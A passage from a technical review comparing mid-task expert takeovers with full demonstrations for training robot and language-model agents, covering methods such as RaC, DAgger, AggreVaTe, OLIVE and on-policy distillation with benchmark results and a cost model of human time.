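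Later *RaC* policies succeeded more often, and their successful runs contained more recoveries. Hu and colleagues compare this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. Retries may explain the higher success rate, but the later policies had also trained on more corrections, which could have improved their first attempts. Retries also take time, and in the simulation *RaC*'s successful runs were longer than any other method's.

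### One intervention, several future states

*RaC* waits until failure is close. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, let the person step in earlier and use a forecast to cover the states the agent would have reached. In their driving simulator it works like this:

1. Once a second, the system predicts the car's next ten positions on the assumption that the agent keeps repeating its current action. It shows them to the person as a line of dots.
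2. If the dots lead to a crash, the person drives for the next ten steps.
3. For each of the first L predicted states, the system records that the person's action is better than the agent's.
4. The agent learns from the person's actual driving by behaviour cloning, and from the recorded comparisons by minimising

ln(1 + [π(agent's action | s) / π(person's action | s)]^β)

Here s is a predicted state, π is the probability the policy gives to an action, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the policy shifts probability from the agent's action to the person's.

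Suppose a car is drifting towards a barrier on the right and the person steers gently left. With L = 4, the agent also learns that steering left is better than its own action at four positions nearer the barrier, which the car never reached. If L is too small, the data miss most of the dangerous positions. Making it too large adds positions where the person's action no longer fits, because a car about to touch the barrier needs a hard turn or the brakes. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that includes both kinds of error, and L = 4 worked best in the driving tests.

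With a human expert, each interactive method had 10,000 steps of training in total.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success on unseen roads |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20,000 | 0% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 5,200 | 23% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| Proxy Value Propagation, the closest competitor | 4,900 | 46% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |

Tests with a trained network as the expert help to explain the gain. The full method reached 81%, but only 42% without the comparisons and 36% when the agent copied the expert's action at the predicted states. This suggests that an action chosen for one state shouldn't be copied a few steps later, but is still a useful sign of which way to go.

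Cai and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. Their method needs a forecast, but a simple formula for the car's motion worked nearly as well as the simulator, and moderate forecast errors did little harm. The forecast assumes that the agent keeps repeating one action, which is sensible for half a second of steering but useless for a coding agent that might search, edit and run a test in three consecutive turns. The method also extends a correction only to later steps, so if the developer in the refund example takes over at turn 12, it won't correct the wrong choice at turn 8.

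### When there is no way back

Rewinding to turn 8 does reach it. Rewinding methods differ in whether the agent also learns the way back. In *RaC*, the operator drives the robot back, and the agent learns that movement. When a robot reverses its own last few seconds, as in *Genie Centurion*, or a simulator loads a saved state, the agent learns only what comes after the rewind.

Some actions can't be reversed. A robot arm that knocks over a cup of coffee can retrace its path, but it can't put the coffee back in the cup. A developer can restore refunds.py, but can't recall the emails that a faulty version sent to customers. In tasks like these, u, the difficulty of repairing the worst mistake, is high, so the expert has to show the agent how to act before it makes the mistake, preferably in a simulator or a test copy of the software. Adding noise is also dangerous in these tasks, because a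 random nudge meant to help prevent accidents can cause one, for example when a robot is near a cliff edge.

Even when an action is reversible, somebody must have saved the earlier state. If the developer restores the code from turn 8 but leaves the history from turn 12, the agent reads about edits that no longer exist. A saved copy also can't restore things outside it, such as a website that has changed since. Without a usable copy, people can rebuild the earlier state by hand, but they may leave out the detail that caused the failure.

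Choosing a starting point is hardest when nobody knows what caused the mistake. If the developer guesses turn 10 when the first bad edit came at turn 8, the demonstration starts with that edit still in place. Going back to turn 1 is safe but takes more of the developer's time. *RaC* reduces this difficulty because an operator can recognise a familiar position without knowing why the robot left it. But a familiar-looking position can still contain the mistake. The gripper may be back above the container but holding the wrong lid, which a heat map of gripper positions won't show. When nobody knows where an attempt went wrong, it may be better for the expert to take over in the failed state and look for the cause, since the agent needs an example of that search too.

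## Do mid-task takeovers beat full demonstrations for language-model agents?

When the expert is a stronger language model, takeovers have usually beaten full demonstrations, often by a few percentage points. Nearly all the controlled experiments use models as experts, because a model can take over in thousands of attempts more easily than a person can. The agents are small models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so that researchers could retrain the same agent on different kinds of data. They are much weaker than the best agents of 2026, so the differences between training methods matter more here than the scores.

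### An agent that rereads its own mistakes

A robot that strays off course and returns is back in a familiar state, but a language-model agent that undoes a mistake is not, because its state includes its history. In the refund example, undoing the edits to invoices.py restores the code but leaves the agent's reasoning about the wrong file in the history. Lauffer adds in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that an agent can drift without making any mistake, because just approaching the problem differently will soon make its history unlike anything in the expert's demonstrations.

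Lauffer and colleagues measured this drift in two agents, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had trained on full demonstrations from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They picked ten software problems and ran 50 attempts per model. At each turn, they used another model to convert the history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, then calculated how far the agents' histories were from Claude's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. Claude's own attempts stayed close to one another, so the drift wasn't just the natural spread of long attempts. The measure also includes harmless differences in wording, so it doesn't show how much the drift hurts performance.

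### One takeover at a random turn

To train agents on the states they reach, Lauffer and colleagues used what they call on-policy expert corrections:

1. The agent starts on a problem and works until a turn drawn at random between 0 and 30.
2. Software rewrites the history in the expert's format, and the expert continues from there. Nobody tells the expert that a different model took the earlier turns.
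3. The researchers discard runs that fail the software's tests or end before the takeover.
4. They also discard runs that repeat an identical action three times in a row or issue 20 file-reading commands in a row.
5. The agent trains only on the expert's turns, with its own turns as context.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, agents trained with mid-task takeovers had a higher success rate than agents trained with full expert demonstrations. The relative gain was 14% for the 7B agent and 13% for the 32B agent. The 32B agent's success rate was 39.0% instead of 34.4%, or 23 more problems solved, with about the same number of training runs (1,922 against 2,000).

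On 500 problems, a gap of 4.6 points is about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. The case for takeovers is stronger than that because both agents improved, and because the 32B agent reached only 36.0% with 3,000 full demonstrations. But scores also depend on the test set-up. The developers of another 32B agent, which trained on about 5,000 full demonstrations, reported 40.2% on the same benchmark. Lauffer and colleagues got 36.4% when they tested that agent. Their own best agent scored 40.0%.

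The 1,922 runs were half takeovers and half full demonstrations, and this mixture worked better than either kind alone. The best agent trained on 961 takeovers and 2,000 full demonstrations.

Later takeovers seemed slightly more useful. The researchers made three equal-sized sets of takeovers, from turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30, and added the same number of full demonstrations to each. The resulting agents solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the problems, respectively. This fits the finding that drift grows over a run, but the third agent solved only eight more problems than the first.

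### When the agent's own successes do harm

When Lauffer and colleagues also trained the 32B agent on its own turns from runs that ended in a working repair, its success rate was 31.8%, compared with 40.0% when training ignored those turns and 31.2% before any of this training. Training it on successful runs that it had completed alone made it considerably worse. Neither practice had much effect on the 7B agent.

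This is probably because tests check the final repair, not how the agent reached it. An agent may read a file in small pieces for 20 turns and then fix an easy bug. The run passes and supplies 20 nearly identical examples of continuing to read instead of acting.

Even a few repetitive runs in the training data can lower an agent's success rate. For the 32B agent, the repetition filter removed 3.6% of the runs, and the success rate was 40.0% with the filter and 36.4% without it. For the 7B agent, the filter removed 8.5%. On a smaller version of the benchmark, that agent scored 13.3% before training, 17% after training with the filter, and 11% after training without it.

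Mandlekar and colleagues' simulated robot arms did better when training included the agent's own actions, but the same may not be true of language-model agents.

### Changing control at every turn

Li and colleagues, in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared a single takeover with turn-by-turn mixing. In mixing, which follows DAgger, either the agent or the expert is chosen at random to act at each turn, and the expert is chosen less often as training progresses. In a single takeover, the agent works alone until a random turn and the expert finishes the task, with the agent's part getting longer as training progresses. In both, the expert also relabels the agent's turns, which Lauffer and colleagues' expert doesn't do.

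The agents had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the expert was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. All the methods in the table used the same collection of training problems. The figures are success rates on the 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that ran on the researchers' system.

| Training method | 4B agent | 8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Full expert demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
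| On-policy distillation (the expert scores the agent's text) | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Single takeover, with relabelling | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing, with relabelling | 27.3% | 29.8% |

On the two agents, mixing beat the strongest baseline, on-policy distillation, by 3.9 and 3.6 points, and full demonstrations by 4.4 and 6.4 points. It beat the single takeover by about one standard error on each agent, so we can't be confident that mixing is better.

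Li and colleagues think that mixing helps because a weak agent working alone soon gets stuck, and the expert must then comment on hopeless situations. With mixing, the expert takes most of the turns early in training, which keeps the runs productive. After about 3,000 training examples, the 4B agent scored 20% on a sample of 100 problems with mixing, compared with 13% with on-policy distillation. With more data, mixing reached 26%, while full demonstrations peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

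Single takeovers did better on the wrong-file mistake from the refund example. Li and colleagues had another model classify the 4B agents' failed repairs, and it found this mistake in 15.7% of them after single takeovers, 19.7% after mixing and 23.8% after full demonstrations. The researchers suggest that longer stretches of expert work help the agent learn to find the right part of the code.

### Keeping the starting states up to date

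Lauffer and colleagues collected their takeovers before training. As the agent improves, it stops making some of the mistakes in those runs and starts reaching other states. OLIVE, from Wang and colleagues' *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States*, has the agent produce new attempts throughout training. The expert takes over briefly in each one, and the agent learns from the expert's text without filtering for success.

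With a 1.7B agent and a 32B expert, OLIVE had the highest success rate in four of five text-based environments. Its clearest win was on ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, where it reached 7.5% and no other method passed 0.75%. On BabyAI, where the agent follows simple instructions in a grid world, OLIVE scored 67.50%, just below Guided-OPD's 67.78%. Guided-OPD, from *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026), mixes expert turns into the agent's runs early in training. All the competing methods were forms of on-policy distillation, so the test doesn't show whether OLIVE beats full demonstrations.

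Two other experiments do make that comparison. In the first, GPT-5.4-mini was the expert on ScienceWorld. The agent trained on full demonstrations was ahead for the first two passes through the problems, but then stopped improving. OLIVE kept improving and was 13% ahead after five passes. The amount of expert help was probably similar, since five takeovers of up to five turns each total at most 25 turns per problem, and a full demonstration could last up to 30. But every takeover was new, while the other agent trained on the same demonstrations five times. Some of OLIVE's advantage may therefore have come from fresh data rather than from where the expert started.

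The second experiment used reasoning puzzles, which the agent answers in one long piece of text. The expert took over after 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote at most 1,024 more. After training, the 4B agent had eight tries at each of 180 test problems. It solved 52.2% of them at least once with OLIVE and 53.3% with training on complete solutions written by the expert, a difference of two problems. Its average success rate on a single try was higher with OLIVE, at 23.5% against 19.9%. OLIVE seems to have made this agent more reliable without increasing the range of problems it could solve. The 1.7B agent did better with OLIVE on both measures.

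Wang and colleagues also used the puzzles to compare fresh attempts with attempts collected once from the original agent. Fresh attempts led to better results and less loss of ability on unrelated tests of mathematics, coding, science and following instructions.

### Scoring a move and playing on from it

In on-policy distillation, the agent attempts the whole task alone, and a stronger model scores every token the agent wrote. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares learning from full demonstrations to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. It compares on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of the novice's own moves.

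A common version of the score is

score = ln(expert's probability for the token) − ln(agent's probability for the token)

Suppose the agent is about to name the file it will open. It gives "invoices" a probability of 0.6 and writes it, but the expert model gives that word only 0.05. The score is ln(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, so training makes the word less likely in that position. If the expert model gave it 0.9 instead, the score would be about +0.4, and training would make the word more likely.

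Like relabelling, scoring can discourage the agent from choosing invoices.py, but unlike a takeover, it never shows the agent how to continue from refunds.py. Scoring also requires the expert's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, while a takeover requires only the expert's text.

The scores may also get less reliable during a long attempt. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* found that the expert model gave steadily lower probabilities to the agent's text as an attempt went on, and that longer training didn't fix this. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) warns that early errors can lead to histories in which the expert's scores are unreliable, so it scores turns selectively.

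Acting more like the expert doesn't always help the agent either, according to *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026). For example, an agent might copy the first step of a plan it can't finish. The paper's method gives extra weight to a turn only if the expert's action there improves the agent's final result. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the expert and agent must reason in compatible ways, and the expert must have abilities the agent hasn't already seen in training.

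### Can the expert get out of the agent's trouble?

A takeover helps only if the expert can work from the state it inherits. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mathematics problems instead of multi-turn tasks. A 4B expert solved problems from the beginning and also continued from partway through a 1.7B agent's attempts, where it couldn't delete or change the agent's text. Its accuracy was 57.80% when it started from the beginning and 53.66% when it continued the agent's attempts.

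The researchers then trained the expert in two ways, rewarding correct final answers in both. One was ordinary reinforcement learning on whole problems. In the other, the expert practised finishing the agent's attempts, which the researchers had cut off at various points.

| Expert | Accuracy from the beginning | Accuracy from the agent's attempts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80% | 53.66% | 4.14 points |
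| After practice on whole problems | 61.60% | 54.15% | 7.45 points |
| After practice on the agent's attempts | 60.20% | 56.70% | 3.50 points |

Practice on whole problems made the expert better at mathematics but hardly any better at rescuing or teaching the agent. When each expert trained a 1.7B agent through a combination of short takeovers and scoring, the agents averaged 45.33% with the original expert, 45.35% with the expert that had practised on whole problems, and 47.65% with the expert that had practised on the agent's attempts. That last expert also helped a 0.6B agent whose attempts it had never practised on.

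The gap could be larger for agents that act on an environment. In mathematics, an expert can write "that was wrong" and start the argument again, but a bad edit to a program stays until somebody finds and undoes it. Lauffer and colleagues' data provide some evidence of this problem. A language model had already solved all 2,308 problems they used for the 32B agent, yet only 62.3% of the takeover runs ended in a working repair. The evidence is weak because Claude would have failed some of the problems from a fresh start too.

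Checking whether the task succeeded filters out failed rescues, but not bad labels for single actions. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) points out that many of an agent's actions prove right or wrong only later, and it criticises DAgger for trusting the expert at every step. Its own method filters out the expert's errors.

### What changes when the expert is a person

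The main reason for using takeovers should still apply whoever corrects the agent. The agent's history fills up with its own text, so full demonstrations by people will miss many of the states it reaches. Developers can also test the outcome of a human takeover, discard failures, and mix in some full demonstrations.

The schedules are harder to transfer to human demonstrators. Under turn-by-turn mixing, a person might have to act at turns 3, 4, 9 and 14, and would have to catch up on the history each time. Li and colleagues' method also needs an expert answer at every turn, so a 30-turn run would require 30 separate decisions. With a single takeover, the person has to catch up only once, but if the turn is chosen at random, they may find nothing wrong. OLIVE's constant supply of new attempts would require people to be on call throughout training. A more practical version would collect human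 takeovers in batches and retrain the agent after each batch.

People also can't give a probability for every token, so they can't be the teacher in standard on-policy distillation. They could grade whole actions instead, but this would give the agent much less information.

Another difference is that expert models write out their reasoning, while people mostly click and type in silence. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how ByteDance dealt with this when developing a computer-use agent. The developers first tried to add reasoning to recorded human actions afterwards, but found it nearly impossible to reconstruct what the person had been thinking. They then had people think aloud while working and transcribed the recordings with software. If the agent is to learn why a person abandoned invoices.py, a human takeover probably needs a similar commentary.

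The size of the gains is the least certain of these results, because in these experiments a stronger model taught a weaker one, often from the same family. A person's text may look much less like the agent's, and a person correcting one of the best current agents may be worse than the agent at parts of the task.

### Corrections that people have written

No published experiment seems to have compared full demonstrations with takeovers for the same language-model agent when people spent equal time on each. But developers already collect human corrections in several forms.

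For *UI-TARS* (2025), the predecessor of UI-TARS-2, annotators corrected mistakes in recorded runs. They supplied the right action for the step where the agent went wrong. They also wrote a step to follow the mistake, which had to acknowledge the error and make up for it. These two corrections resemble the developer's labels for turns 8 and 9 in the refund example.

For UI-TARS-2, annotators corrected the agent during live runs. At each step, the agent proposed actions with its reasoning, and the annotator either accepted one or substituted a better one. The developers periodically updated the agent and the tasks so that annotators kept working on its current weaknesses. The report's description of all this data as strictly on-policy is too strong, because once a person has replaced an action, the agent continues from a state it might never have reached alone. UI-TARS-2 scored 47.5% on OSWorld,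 a test of computer use, but its training also included a lot of reinforcement learning, so the score doesn't show how much the corrections helped.

The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how people and a stronger model each correct an agent that operates phones. Annotators replay a failed run, find the first important error, and give the right action and a short reason. They correct only that error because most later ones follow from it. The wrong action stays in the history so that the recovery can start from the situation it caused. Separately, the stronger model scores live runs and takes over for a limited number of steps after several low scores in a row.

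In the refund example, a person would correct turn 8 and the model would demonstrate the clean-up. This seems a good use of human time, because the person only has to make the one decision the agent got wrong. The agent completed 72.0% of the tasks on Xiaomi's own test with real phones, though again this score reflects the whole training process.

People can also correct a type of mistake instead of a single run. In *Memento No More* (2025), they read a failed run, wrote instructions that helped a model find other steps with the same mistake, and wrote a hint for correcting them. Each hint took about 19 minutes, including five to read the failed run, so the 24 hints for a set of office tasks took 7.6 hours. Writing a hint is a slow way to make a single correction, but one hint can fix the same mistake in many runs.

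Ordinary use also produces corrections, though many don't include the right action. *SWE-chat* (2026) describes a user who asked a coding agent to update a README file. The agent started running installation commands, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. An agent could learn from this that it had made a mistake, but it wouldn't see how to do the task correctly. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains agents on signals of this kind, including repeated requests and explicit feedback.

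In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 400 runs in which people shared web tasks with an agent, with more than 4,200 human and agent actions. They used the runs to train models to predict when people would step in, not to teach an agent what those people did next. Training made these predictions 61% to 63% more accurate, and users rated agents that could predict interventions 36.8% more useful.

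## How long should the expert continue, and which attempts deserve help?

Lauffer and colleagues let their expert model finish every task it took over, while Wang and colleagues stopped theirs after at most five turns. A longer takeover shows the agent more of the task but uses expert time that could have gone to another attempt.

### Roll-in and roll-out

Researchers call everything before the teaching point the roll-in and everything after it the roll-out. In a full demonstration the expert does both. In a takeover the agent does the roll-in and the expert does the roll-out. *Learning to Search for Dependencies* (2015) puts DAgger in the same class as takeovers. In DAgger the expert labels actions without carrying out the roll-out, but a recommended action may be best only if somebody as good as the expert continues from there.

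Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, used real roll-outs to measure how much each mistake costs. Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, repeats four steps:

1. The agent works on the task until a randomly chosen step.
2. It tries an action there, which may be a random one.
3. The expert finishes the task, and the developer records the total cost from that action onwards, called the cost-to-go.
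4. The developer retrains the policy on the data from all rounds, so that it picks the actions with the lowest cost-to-go.

In the refund example, suppose the developer would need three more turns to finish if the agent opens refunds.py at turn 8, and five more if it edits invoices.py instead. If the agent deletes the customer database, all the remaining turns are wasted. DAgger counts the edit and the deletion as one error each. AggreVaTe counts the edit as two lost turns and the deletion as 19.

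Counting all errors equally can favor a bad policy. Ross and Bagnell point out that once a car has driven off a cliff, the expert is easy to imitate because it just goes straight. DAgger could therefore settle on a policy that drives off the cliff, since that policy would rarely disagree with the expert afterwards.

Measuring how many turns each error wastes also gives a tighter guarantee. DAgger's bound, u·T·e, treats every error as if it were the worst one. Suppose nine errors in ten waste one turn and the tenth wastes 20, so the average is 2.9. With T = 100 and e = 0.001, DAgger's bound is 2, while using the average gives 0.29. The drawback is that each completed roll-out yields a single number, which is little data for the time a person spends on it.

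### When the expert's roll-out misleads

AggreVaTe scores an action by how well the expert would do after it, but the agent may do much worse from the same point. Ross and Bagnell describe two roads to the same destination. One is short and runs along a cliff, and the other is long and safe. The expert drives the cliff road quickly, so turning onto it has the lower cost-to-go. An agent that can't steer well enough will learn to take that road and eventually fall off, even though it could have managed the safe one.

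*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) works out which combinations of roll-in and roll-out a developer can trust. Its method, LOLS, starts with the agent's roll-in, then tries every available action. After each action, either the expert or the agent, chosen at random, finishes the task. The expert's roll-outs show what is possible, while the agent's show what the agent can manage by itself.

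They tested the combinations on parsing, in which a program works out which word in a sentence depends on which other word. The experts were also programs. One always chose the best available action, one did so only in obvious cases, and one chose arbitrarily. The figures are the percentages of words that the trained parser linked to the right word.

| Roll-in | Roll-out | Verdict from the theory | Best expert | Partly good expert | Arbitrary expert |
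|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | Can fail badly | 87.2 | 83.3 | 68.7 |
| Expert | Either, at random | Can fail badly | 89.7 | 87.2 | 65.4 |
| Expert | Agent | Can fail badly | 88.2 | 81.6 | 66.7 |
| Agent | Expert | Can mislead if the expert is flawed | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Agent | Either, at random | Good | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Agent | Agent | As hard as reinforcement learning | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

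An expert's roll-in can fail even when the developer tries other actions along the way. Suppose the expert would go left at the first junction but could also finish perfectly after going right. Both turns then get the same score, so the agent may learn to go right. It would then have to guess at the next decision on that road, because the expert always made that decision during training and the agent has no example of it.

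Chang and colleagues conclude that an expert's roll-in is always bad, which is slightly too strong. With the best expert and the agent's own roll-outs, the expert's roll-in scored higher than the agent's (88.2 against 86.9), and in part-of-speech tagging the choice of roll-in made almost no difference.

Takeovers for language-model agents use the same roll-ins and roll-outs, but to provide examples rather than to score actions. Li and colleagues call their single takeovers "AggreVaTe-style", although their agent copies the expert's actions and never learns how good or bad an action is. A roll-out that serves as an example can stop after any turn, whereas one that scores an action normally has to reach the end of the task.

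### One turn, a few turns or all of them

If the expert stops after one turn, every example comes from a state the agent reached alone, but if the expert continues for five turns, only one example in five does, because the other four follow expert actions. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the shortest continuation. The agent completes its attempt, and the expert model then writes one step from each state along the way, which is a form of relabelling.

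*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* tested different lengths on three kinds of task, again with stronger models as experts:

- HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The 3B agent had five turns and trained on 1,000 questions.
- ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores. The 0.5B agent had 50 turns and trained on 32 tasks.
- OpenThoughts-TB-Dev consists of 70 command-line tasks. The 8B agent trained on other command-line tasks, where it had up to 32 turns.

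Each agent first learned from full demonstrations by behaviour cloning and then attempted the training tasks. The researchers picked a random turn from each attempt, and the expert continued from there for one turn, a few turns or all the remaining ones. They kept every continuation, successful or not, and trained a fresh copy of the agent on the demonstrations and continuations together. For comparison, they spent the same money on more full demonstrations instead of continuations.

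The table gives the shortest takeovers that clearly improved on the initial agent and at least matched the best agent trained only on full demonstrations. Gains are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Tasks | Expert turns per takeover | Gain over the initial agent | Gain over the best full-demonstration agent | Saving in expert cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | 1.55 (1.19 to 1.91) | 0.50 (0.14 to 0.86) | 20.4% |
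| Command line | 3 | 7.65 (1.77 to 13.65) | 5.43 (0.43 to 10.41) | 82.7% |
| ALFWorld | All remaining | 3.96 (1.45 to 6.53) | 1.12 (−1.49 to 3.82) | 4.9% |

On ALFWorld, the interval includes zero and the saving is small, so takeovers did about as well as full demonstrations. On HotpotQA, the gain is real but tiny.

The 82.7% saving on the command line is large mainly because extra full demonstrations hardly helped. The agent scored 11.4% after 1,520 full demonstrations and 13.2% after all 15,209, with a peak of 13.6% in between. With 760 three-turn takeovers in the mixture, it scored 19.1%, even though the extra demonstrations had the advantage of covering new tasks and the takeovers didn't. The full demonstrations in the mixture were still useful, since an agent trained on the same number of examples, all of them three-turn takeovers, scored only 14.7%. All these figures are imprecise because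 there were only 70 test tasks.

Takeovers of a few turns came close to full continuations in most cases.

| Tasks | Expert turns | Compared with one turn | Compared with all remaining turns | Saving compared with all remaining turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | +0.41 | −0.07 | 14.3% |
| HotpotQA | 3 | +0.51 | +0.03 | 4.2% |
| Command line | 3 | +7.76 | −0.59 | 21.6% |
| ALFWorld | 3 | +0.75 | −3.82 | about 30% |
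| ALFWorld | 5 | +2.80 | −1.77 | 22.0% |

A single turn was clearly too short on HotpotQA and the command line. On the command line, three turns cost only 11% more in total than one, partly because most of the cost of reading the agent's history comes before the expert model's first action. On ALFWorld, three turns were clearly worse than a full continuation. How many turns count as "a few" therefore depends on the task, since two turns are a large part of a five-turn HotpotQA attempt but a small part of a 50-turn household chore in ALFWorld.

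Short takeovers also used little computing time. On a separate set of 128 ALFWorld tasks, an agent trained with three-turn takeovers succeeded 77.2% of the time in unfamiliar homes, and its training used 0.67 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation peaked at 72.9% during a 9.9 GPU-hour run. Much of the difference in GPU-hours came from idle hardware, since the distillation run needed only about twice as many calculations.

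### Why late expert turns can be poor examples

Longer continuations can also reduce accuracy. In one HotpotQA comparison, removing everything the expert did after its third turn cut the training text by only 1.6%, but accuracy rose by 0.34 points. On ALFWorld, removing everything after the fifth turn cut the text by 2.2% and raised accuracy by 1.40 points.

They suspect that the longest continuations come from an expert that struggled before succeeding, so the late turns show wandering instead of skill. Those turns are also furthest from anything the agent did. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The ALFWorld interval includes zero, the HotpotQA interval only just excludes it, and these were two of twelve comparisons. The ALFWorld result in the previous table also shows that some of what the expert does after turn three is worth learning.

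Robotics researchers have other reasons to stop the expert early. If the expert hands back control late, the recording fills with movements the robot can already make. Hu and colleagues ended the attempt after a correction.

### Helping only the failures

An agent that would have succeeded anyway may have little to learn from a takeover. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* therefore tested a rule that sends only failed attempts to the expert and keeps only the continuations that succeed. The expert continued to the end of the task in each case. Compared with continuing every attempt and keeping everything, this rule cut expert cost by 30.4% on HotpotQA and 41.5% on ALFWorld. Accuracy fell by 0.48 points on HotpotQA and 1.40 points on ALFWorld, though the ALFWorld loss could be due to chance. When late turns were also removed, as described above, the agent came within 0.14 points of the full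 version on both benchmarks.

The rule contains two filters, but only the first, applied before the expert starts work, saves expert time. Suppose the agent makes 100 attempts, 60 of them fail, and the expert takes five turns to continue an attempt. Continuing every attempt takes 500 expert turns, while continuing only the failures takes 300. If the expert fails to rescue a third of the failures and the developer discards those continuations, 200 turns remain for training, but the expert still took 300.

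When the researchers used only the later filter, the training data shrank by 32.5% on HotpotQA and 10.8% on ALFWorld. The expert's workload didn't change, and accuracy didn't clearly differ on either set of tasks.

Discarding failed rescues also introduces selection bias. If the expert succeeds 90% of the time from one state and 30% from another, the first will appear three times as often in the data, although the agent may need more help with the second.

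Filtering beforehand requires being able to check whether the agent failed, which wasn't possible for the command-line training tasks. The agent also has to finish before anyone knows the result, so the developer must then restore the situation at the chosen turn. A random takeover avoids most of this work if the developer picks the turn in advance and the expert steps in live.

Choosing the takeover turn at random can still favour longer attempts. Lauffer and colleagues drew the turn from a fixed range and discarded the draw if the agent had already finished. Suppose half the tasks take the agent two turns and half take 100. If the range covers all 100 turns, this method gives the long tasks about 98% of the takeovers. Drawing from the turns the agent took in each attempt, as in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, splits the takeovers evenly between short and long tasks.

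### Finding the turn that mattered

A failed attempt may contain one turn where help would be far more useful than elsewhere. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such turns in ALFWorld, using a program that could find the shortest way to finish from any situation. The paper called an action a pivotal mistake if it made the shortest way to finish longer or made the task impossible.

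Across three models, 59% of failed attempts contained an action that moved the agent further from the goal. The first such action typically came at turn 8 to 12 out of 30, and the agent then used another 18 to 21 turns without recovering. In the other 41%, the agent never moved further from the goal but ran out of turns, so there was no single action to correct.

The researchers replayed 72 failed attempts by an 8B agent from the pivotal mistake, with different kinds of help.

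| Help from the program | Attempts that then succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| One correct action at a later turn | 17% |
| One correct action in place of the mistake | 59% |
| Two correct actions just after the mistake | 58% |
| Three correct actions just after the mistake | 62% |

So two turns of help right after the mistake worked about as well as preventing it. A human expert wouldn't know the shortest solution, so they would probably achieve lower figures than these.

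Those results measure rescue rather than teaching. In training, an expert model had to find the mistakes itself, and in about 78% of failed attempts it picked a turn within one turn of a real mistake. It then named the action the agent should have taken and the right actions for the next turn or two, called recovery turns. On ALFWorld, a 1.7B agent trained this way succeeded 73.7% of the time, compared with 62.6% when the same help came at random turns. Correcting only the mistakes, with extra weight on those corrections, gave 72.5%, so the recovery turns added little to overall success. But when He and colleagues started trained 8B agents just after each of the 72 mistakes, those trained with recovery turns recovered more often, by 26.9 percentage points. One recovery turn worked best for shopping and search tasks, and two worked best for ALFWorld.

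### An hour of a person's time

None of these experiments measured human time, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a developer has one hour, enough for either two full 30-minute demonstrations or twelve takeovers that each need two minutes of reading and three minutes of acting. The demonstrations produce 60 minutes of recorded work and the takeovers produce 36. The takeovers are the better choice only if the agent learns more than 1.67 times as much from each recorded minute of takeover as from each recorded minute of demonstration.

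Let r be the reading time, a the acting time, and v the value of a minute of takeover compared with a minute of full demonstration. Takeovers win when

v × a / (r + a) > 1, which is the same as r < a(v − 1)

If v is 2 and the developer acts for three minutes, takeovers lose their advantage once reading takes three minutes. If v is 1, any reading makes takeovers the worse choice.

v probably falls as a takeover goes on. Suppose the first minute is worth four minutes of full demonstration, the second three, the third two and the fourth only half a minute. The developer should continue as long as the next minute is worth more than the average per minute so far, including reading time. After two minutes of reading and two of acting, the average is 7/4, or 1.75. The third minute is worth 2, so they should continue. That raises the average to 1.8, but the fourth minute is worth only 0.5, so they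 should stop.

| Reading time per takeover | Best acting time | Takeovers per hour | Value of the hour, in minutes of full demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 24 | 168 |
| 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 12 | 108 |
| 4 minutes | 3 minutes | 8.6 | 77 |
| 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 6.7 | 60 |
| 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 4.6 | 42 |

An hour of full demonstrations is worth 60 by definition, so six minutes of reading cancels the advantage of takeovers. Short takeovers are better when reading is quick, because starting another one takes little time.

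The same calculation can include the two filters. Suppose half of the twelve takeovers come from attempts that were going well, and the agent learns nothing from them. The hour is then worth 54, less than the full demonstrations. If automatic tests pick out the failed attempts beforehand, the hour is worth 108. If the developer instead discards a third of the takeovers after they are finished, it is worth 72.

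Failed attempts may also take longer to read because their histories contain wrong turns and misleading explanations. If reading each one took six minutes instead of two, the hour would be worth 60 even with perfect screening, the same as two full demonstrations.
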